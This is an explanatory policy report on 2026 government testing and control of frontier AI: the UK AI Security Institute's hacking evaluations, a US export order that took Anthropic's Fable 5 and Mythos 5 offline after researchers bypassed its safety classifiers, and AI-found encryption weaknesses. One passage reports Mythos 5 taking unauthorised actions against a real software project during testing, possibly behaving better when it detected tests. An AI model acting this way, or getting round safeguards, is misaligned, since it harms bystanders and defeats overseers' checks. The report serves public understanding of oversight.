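Part of OpenAI's argument doesn't address the dispute with the White House. *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says that testing frontier models takes expertise, resources and access that "no state can fully replicate". This is a reason to prefer federal testing to state testing, but the NSA is federal too. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because it has worked with CAISI since 2024 and would find CAISI, which tests by agreement, easier to deal with than the NSA, whose threshold it can't see. Remler, who doesn't sell models, reached a similar view. Given CAISI's experience, he called its absence from the order's lead agencies "a mystery". CAISI's mandate also includes biological risks, which the NSA's benchmark does not.

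The Federation of American Scientists proposed a compromise on 9 October that would keep the benchmark secret and leave the final decision with cleared agencies. The Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from research centres that work mainly for the government, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They would be less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. They could still catch technical errors, though they would have to finish within the 30 days.

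The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a water company or a small hospital could see whether it qualified. This would be the easier of the two changes, because NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the benchmark.

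## The UK AI Security Institute: state testing outside the intelligence services

The AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's office for testing frontier models, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry outside the intelligence services and the military. It can't demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer. It publishes many of its results, whereas the NSA's benchmark and threshold are classified.

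### From taskforce to institute

The UK government announced a £100 million taskforce on general-purpose AI models in April 2023. Its advisers included the director of GCHQ, so the intelligence services were involved from the start. In November 2023, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. According to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, it was the first publicly backed institute of its kind.

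The AI Security Institute said in April 2026 that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, so dangerous hacking ability can't have prompted ministers to create the institute. They acted on a forecast, which meant Britain had testers and a record of past results when Claude Mythos arrived. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in *That Mythos moment* that the institute had run the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms.

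Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg describes the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. It pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* with bringing top technical talent into government.

### "Safety" becomes "Security"

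Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* notes that "safety" is a wider term than "security" because it also covers misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society. Kyle was right that the security work wasn't new, but the government added a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and the new name gave social harms a lower priority.

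The institute remained interested in models that behave harmfully even when no criminal is misusing them. In a written statement of 24 February, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, Kyle warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves".

### The links with GCHQ and defence

The institute's main link with the intelligence services is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on protecting their networks. The NCSC is part of GCHQ (Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*) and does roughly the same job as the NSA's protective side.

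The NCSC helps AISI design its tests and then uses the results. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two models had beaten its hardest hacking exercise. The same day, the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less of their networks to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

The institute also works with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory to assess risks, as Silicon Republic's *UK’s AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus* (2025) reported. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treats this partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. An agreement to study risks is weak evidence of that, but eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* also lists "the wider national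 security community" among the institute's partners. GCHQ, which defends British networks and attacks foreign ones, could use the institute's findings for both. The intelligence services don't control the institute's testing, but the two can still share information.

### Testing by consent

Leading developers voluntarily let the institute test their models before release, and they benefit from doing so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that these tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. A favourable or alarming result also carries more weight when it comes from a state body than from a company with a product to sell.

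The government has other reasons to stay on good terms with the developers. When it announced the institute's new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI for economic growth. A ministry that wants a company's investment may be reluctant to embarrass it with a bad test result, even if nobody asks the testers to hold back.

AISI tests both closed and open-weight models. It publishes success rates and descriptions of its exercises, as well as Inspect, the free software it uses to run its tests. When it set out its approach in 2024, it reserved the right to withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. That is sensible for a working exploit or a recipe for a pathogen, but it also means readers can't know how representative the published results are.

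### Claude Mythos and "The Last Ones"

In April 2026 the institute published results from two kinds of tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". These test one skill at a time. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

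The second was a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

Mythos finished 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished any. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

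A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose that a model has the same chance *q* of completing each step and can't retry. Then

chance of completing all 32 steps = *q*^32

A model that finishes 30% of its attempts would have a *q* of about 96%, and one that finishes 60% would have a *q* of about 98%. The formula leaves out that real steps vary in difficulty and that models can try again, but it shows how a slight improvement in *q* could double the number of successful attacks.

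A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ at least as much as the newer and earlier versions did about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", an exercise in attacking industrial control systems that no model had previously completed, and gains on both exercises are harder to attribute to luck. The earlier version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

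Hacking was easier in the April exercise than it usually is, because the network had no defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, Mythos was still improving when it reached its token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have done better.

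### A harder test, soon beaten

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the network's design. The earlier exercises contained a weak path for models to find, but the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers planted no such path in Zero Energy and gave it stronger security controls.

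| Exercise | Model | Results published | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

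Twelve successes out of 12 are much stronger evidence than 3 out of 10. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

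The result also has limits. AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model this way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". His staff had already shortened their estimate of how long models' hacking ability takes to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The newer figure implies nearly sixfold growth in a year, rather than 2.8-fold, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. At this rate, an exercise that takes five months to build may be out of date when it opens.

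AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within days. The institute's findings supported OpenAI's judgement that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold in the company's safety rules. OpenAI alone decided to launch the model, and the institute's results became public about two weeks later.

### How far outsiders can check

The institute publishes its test set-ups and numbers of attempts, so readers can see that a result of 3 out of 10 comes from a small sample or that a simulated network had no defenders. But outsiders can't check the measurements by repeating the most important tests, because they would need both the simulated network and a version of the model without its safeguards.

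Publication also makes disagreements with developers public. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against a real software project. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models detecting that they were being tested. AISI's willingness to contradict a company whose cooperation it relies on is some evidence of its independence. The incident also shows that a government's tests can harm people who are not involved in them.

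### Washington's restrictions in autumn 2026

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of American organisations but did not give AISI access. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards on biology and hacking. Fable went on general sale, so the institute could use it like any other customer, but its tighter safeguards made it a poor substitute for Mythos in tests of how dangerous the model was.

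On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan, an official explained that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American and that the White House had treated "every new frontier model" this way. If the policy already existed in April, it didn't stop AISI from getting early access to Mythos Preview.

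The security argument applies more strongly to a wide release than to a test by a close ally. Every extra copy of a model creates some risk of theft, but AISI was looking for dangers that would also worry the US government. The delay also meant British organisations might wait longer for advice on defending themselves.

The White House soon backed down. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption had begun more than three weeks earlier. The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that at least OpenAI resumed cooperation.

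### Dependence on American models

Anthropic appears to have excluded the British at the White House's request, without needing an order. It had good reason to comply, since the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to cut off foreign users of its models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the US administration was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

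Britain has little leverage over American AI developers. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American company. Parliament could require developers to submit models for testing as a condition of selling them in Britain, but a company could respond by launching there later. Such a law might therefore secure a test before a model reached British customers, but probably not before it reached American ones. If the US government forbade early access, an American developer would comply, because the US government could do it more harm than Britain could.

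AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but this doesn't help it assess the most capable closed models, where testing gives the earliest warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access. They propose that it help set standards for private British testing firms, build on the popularity of Inspect, and study neglected problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. This work would keep its staff useful during another interruption, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased American model can do.

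Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the British government was also preparing to call for international regulation. An agreement guaranteeing allies' access would address the problem more directly than a domestic law, if the United States accepted it.

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Several of these institutes use Inspect, which makes it easier for them to compare results and divide the work. Kyle promised to share AISI's research with allies, so a country that can't get access to a model may still learn something about it from AISI. But if they all rely on AISI's early access, the White House can cut them all off with a single request.

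## The June 2026 export order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, and within hours the company had switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. Commerce relied on export law, which it had never used to control access to an AI model, and no court ruled on whether the law allowed this.

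### Eighteen days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When Anthropic put Fable on general sale on 9 June, it added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block hacking-related requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not get anything dangerous.

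Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way round the safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them and wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's security team reportedly alerted the White House (InfoQ, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the government's calls says that Anthropic dismissed the concerns. A source close to the company says that officials asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes without giving details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix a fault. Both may be right, because Anthropic could have offered to fix the fault while declining to withdraw the model. Bove cites a Politico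 report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the ban covered its own foreign staff.

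Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable stayed offline. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Commerce's testers at CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

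Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for weaknesses itself, tell officials about malicious use and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

### How dangerous the bypass was

Trump's adviser David Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials told Fox Business it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If they were right, anyone with an account could have used a model Anthropic was reserving for vetted defenders.

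Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. An export ban could hardly keep this capability from China, because a Chinese model already had it.

These tests are good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but they don't rule out that the same method could have reached something worse. Anthropic was also defending its product. Its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), mentions "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but not the exploit code. However, the way the dispute ended supports Anthropic's position. Officials accepted a filter aimed at one technique, which would have been a poor remedy for a bypass that unlocked everything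 Mythos can do.

### A letter to one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually does this through published regulations, but it can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which requires that company to get a licence for any export the letter describes. The bureau has regularly used these letters to stop chip firms from supplying particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The letters are private and take effect without public comment, which makes sense when a shipment is imminent.

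Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is a provision of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows the government to require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Export law also applies inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.

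Suppose a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco asks Fable to check a program. Her request goes to a data centre, the model runs there, and a few paragraphs come back. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that Commerce might be trying to control:

| What Commerce controls | Does the engineer receive it? | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
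| The model's weights | No | Well, but the control would affect only foreign staff who handle the weights |
| The model's answers | Yes | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed for a controlled item, such as hacking software |
| Any use of the model | Yes | Poorly, because export controls have not traditionally covered online use of software |

The government's best argument is that the models' answers may include "technology," which the regulations define broadly enough that it could cover working attack code. Anthropic plainly releases each answer to the person who asked for it. If the classifiers can't reliably stop dangerous answers, Commerce could argue that only a ban on all foreign use would be enough. It could add that foreign users could copy a model by distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to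 Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, also accepts that the models' reported hacking skills were a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

Lutnick, by contrast, restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone make. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, his department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving its code or technology, is not an export. The rules on deemed exports also exclude a program's object code, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that if object code isn't treated as a controlled release despite this laborious extraction, access to a model shouldn't be treated as one because of distillation.

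Congress also seems to have thought that Commerce lacked this power. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would have had little point if the controls already covered such use. The regulation on military intelligence applies to named countries, and Canada is not one of them, but the order covered Canadians.

These are strong objections to the order Lutnick wrote. Commerce could more easily have defended a narrow ban on supplying attack code to users in the named countries, although users can disguise their location.

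The order may also have been intended to keep Fable from Americans, a purpose that export law doesn't serve. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this and knew that a ban on foreigners would achieve it. Officials' earlier request that Anthropic pause the release altogether supports this reading, as does one official's statement that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

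In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the Act's procedure for identifying emerging technologies, which includes public notice. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming that the government had exceeded its authority under the Act. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption software had ended in much the same way, after the government relaxed its rules before the judges could settle the question.

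### OpenAI's turn

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that it did not expect the government to approve each customer. On 26 June, about 20 approved companies got access. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including network defenders. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

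OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, which was true in that Commerce sent it no order. But it agreed two weeks after Anthropic's models had gone offline, and it could easily imagine receiving a similar order if it refused.

Officials also held back OpenAI, with which they were on much better terms, out of concern about the same kind of ability. This is evidence that the June restrictions were more than another round in the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Politics may still have affected how officials imposed the restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, publicly celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. However, the two cases also differed because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 and did what officials asked.

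In December VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name them, and they may include the June cases. If they do not, officials have stopped models that the public has never heard of.

### Consent without rules

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, reaches the same conclusion. But Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaims any compulsory licensing.

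An ordinary licence, such as a pilot's, requires official consent, but applicants can read the criteria in advance and appeal against a refusal. Licensing is de facto when developers need official consent in practice, whether or not they have published criteria or a right to appeal. Without those protections, it is harder for developers to plan and easier for officials to abuse their power.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Reviews since August |
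|---|---|---|---|
| Consent needed? | Yes, formally for foreigners and in effect for everyone | In practice, customer by customer | Formally no; in practice unclear |
| Known criteria? | None | None | A classified threshold and a framework that only selected companies have seen |
| Right of appeal? | Private talks; the customer's lawsuit ended without a ruling | None announced | None in the executive order |

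The two June cases meet the test of consent. Whether developers have needed consent ever since is less certain, because there is little evidence of later refusals and the framework remains voluntary on paper. One forced shutdown may be enough to make developers ask first, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that waits is obeying, cooperating or not ready.

The lack of criteria is easier to establish. The Foundation for American Innovation claims in an article that even the administration didn't know what would make it comfortable with releasing a model as capable as Mythos. Publishing the testing framework would have helped, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy.

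Anthropic has proposed criteria for one part of the problem, jailbreaks. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first, on Anthropic's evidence, because weaker models could do the same things. The companies would benefit from a lenient scale, so a government that adopted a scale would need to set its own cut-off. But if officials had to publish a score, they would at least have to explain why they were restricting Fable and not GPT-5.5.

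### What speed buys

There is a serious case for acting within hours. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one of them can use it to attack hospitals or banks, a government that spends months consulting on a regulation will act too late. Officials also can't publish all their evidence immediately, because describing the weakness might help attackers.

The strength of this case depends on how much officials know, and that changes from day to day. A shutdown is worthwhile while

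chance that the bypass is serious × daily damage if it is > daily cost of the shutdown

Suppose officials estimate a 5% chance that keeping the models online would cause $1 billion a day in damage, while a shutdown would cost customers $20 million a day. The expected damage is $50 million a day, so they should suspend the models immediately. If a few days of tests lower the estimate to 1%, the expected damage falls to $10 million a day, which is less than the cost of the shutdown. These invented figures show why thin evidence can justify a short suspension without justifying a long one. Checking whether other models could do the same things as Fable should not have taken 18 days.

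The shutdown hurt customers. Legion complained that each day without Fable eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing (Fortune, 2026), and the shutdown interrupted the work of some of the people the order was meant to protect. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the model unless the company got a licence, though some of them might have helped to fix it.

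The order gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls it an advertisement for other countries to build their own AI, because Washington had shown that it could cut them off without giving a reason. Semafor reported frustration among European officials and other allies. A single shutdown probably won't persuade many businesses to give up the best models available, but it gives governments an argument for funding alternatives.

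The formula also leaves out political leverage. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not welcome a company whose main product the government could switch off. To get Fable back, Anthropic promised officials early access to future models, dedicated staff and computing power for their research. These may all be good ideas, but if the government had a standing power to require them, it would not have needed to negotiate while holding the company's product offline. The Center for American Progress describes a more alarming scenario, in which an administration secretly grants early access to one party's national committee before an election and denies it to the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it.

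Large developers could also come to like the arrangement. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the leading firms may prefer informal deals with the White House to ordinary regulation, because they have access to officials that their smaller rivals lack. OpenAI's complaints about GPT-5.6 suggest that the leading firms don't like the arrangement yet.

### Should Congress create a power to block releases?

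Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Days before the order, Amodei had called for a power to block or deter releases that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. In its statement of 12 June, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its support is not disinterested, because a company that expects to pass such a test may gain from a law that burdens its rivals, though the law would bind Anthropic too.

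The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes the most detailed proposal. CAISI would assess models, and the export bureau could restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. Before any emergency order, the government would have to find broad, continuing harm. It would send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable order, which lasted 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have answered it with its comparison of other models. The article acknowledges that companies may tell CAISI less if what they disclose can lead to a ban.

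In July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a different bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to CyberScoop, it would let the cybersecurity agency CISA order developers to build in a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The bill addresses models that behave dangerously on their own more than models that people misuse.

Other critics oppose giving the government any power to block releases. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued a month before the order that any such power would become a political tool, however good the intentions behind it. It preferred voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, condemns the export order but suggests that Anthropic will use it to get the pre-release licensing the company always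 wanted. The essay calls instead for a law with clear standards and civilian control.

The fear of political abuse is well founded, but the June order shows that the danger already exists under current law. Commerce stopped Fable without any statute on AI releases. To deny the government that power, Congress would have to exclude the remote use of models from export law. Supporters of a new blocking power would need a similar limit, or officials could avoid the new procedure by sending an is-informed letter. The bill that the House passed in January would instead confirm that Commerce can control remote use.

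## The 2026 request to pause research on breaking encryption

In the autumn of 2026, according to unnamed sources, the administration asked developers to stop a line of internal research. Their unreleased models had begun to find weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. The export order in June, by contrast, had withdrawn a finished product.

### What public-key encryption protects

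When a customer opens a bank's website, her browser uses public-key encryption, which needs no secret shared in advance, to agree with the bank on a temporary key that scrambles everything they send each other. The browser also uses it to check the bank's digital signature, a number that only the real bank could have produced. Phones check signatures before installing an update. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists private chats, Wi-Fi networks, cars and electricity grids among the other things that cryptography protects.

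Each scheme depends on a calculation that is easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, impractical in the other. In RSA, for example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. Nobody has proved that a quick method is impossible. Cryptographers trust a scheme because many capable people have looked for a shortcut and failed.

A mathematical weakness is a shortcut of this kind. It is present in every correct implementation of the scheme, so programmers can't repair it by changing a few lines of code, as they can with an ordinary software flaw. Users have to switch to larger keys, if those help, or to a different scheme.

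A shortcut can also be real but too slow to use. Suppose a scheme should take 2^128 steps to break and someone finds a way to do it in 2^100. Cryptographers may call the scheme "broken", but the attack would still take about 460 billion years at 88 billion steps a second, the speed of the machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998.

Engineers were already planning to replace the two main families of public-key encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, because a large quantum computer could break both, though nobody has built one yet. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes the replacements as algorithms designed to withstand such a machine. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a presidential order of June 2026 set deadlines for the government's most important systems of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures, and gave agencies until 2035 to finish.

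### HAWK and the factoring records

HAWK, a candidate for a new American digital signature standard, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

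Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts that work by a factor of about 18 quintillion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery did the public no harm, and it may have prevented a bad standard.

The second piece of evidence concerns factoring, the hard problem that RSA encryption relies on. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with an AI coding agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines.

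The HAWK result shows a model helping to find new mathematics, while the RSA records show models making a known method more efficient, which matters to anyone who still uses short keys. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. However, by the usual rule of thumb, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit record.

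### The warnings of December

On 30 November Anthropic published a paper describing a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers found the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Many people confused Anthropic's paper with the unpublished findings that prompted the government's warning two days later.

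On 2 December the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. Chips and built-in software needed particular care because their signature checks might be impossible to update after purchase.

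In its guidance, the agency told operators to remove several unapproved methods from national security systems, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies rely on. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance did not call these methods broken, and that it suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

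On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and were unrelated to the paper of 30 November. The companies withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries. They promised to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

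Neither statement explained why the threat was not immediate. VandeHei, whose report on the NSA appeared the next day, gave a likely reason: the developers had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, a rich state attacking a few valuable targets would benefit first. The government's wording is consistent with that, since such a threat could be immediate without being widespread.

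The algorithms involved can still only be inferred. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. The government or the developers had briefed Cloudflare, and its chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one common elliptic curve was "broken", in the cryptographers' sense. No official has confirmed either account, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

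### The reported pause

The companies and the government have both acknowledged the discoveries and their private talks about them, but the reports of a request to pause the research rely on unnamed sources. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the administration had asked the developers to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. The same day, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026).

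Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, summarises what these people told Reuters about timing. Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, and Google had nearly stopped such research in November. *The Information* had reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November. The rules under consideration would go beyond a pause:

- people doing sensitive AI work on code-breaking would need government security clearances
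- the NSA would get a first look at any significant finding
- developers would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption

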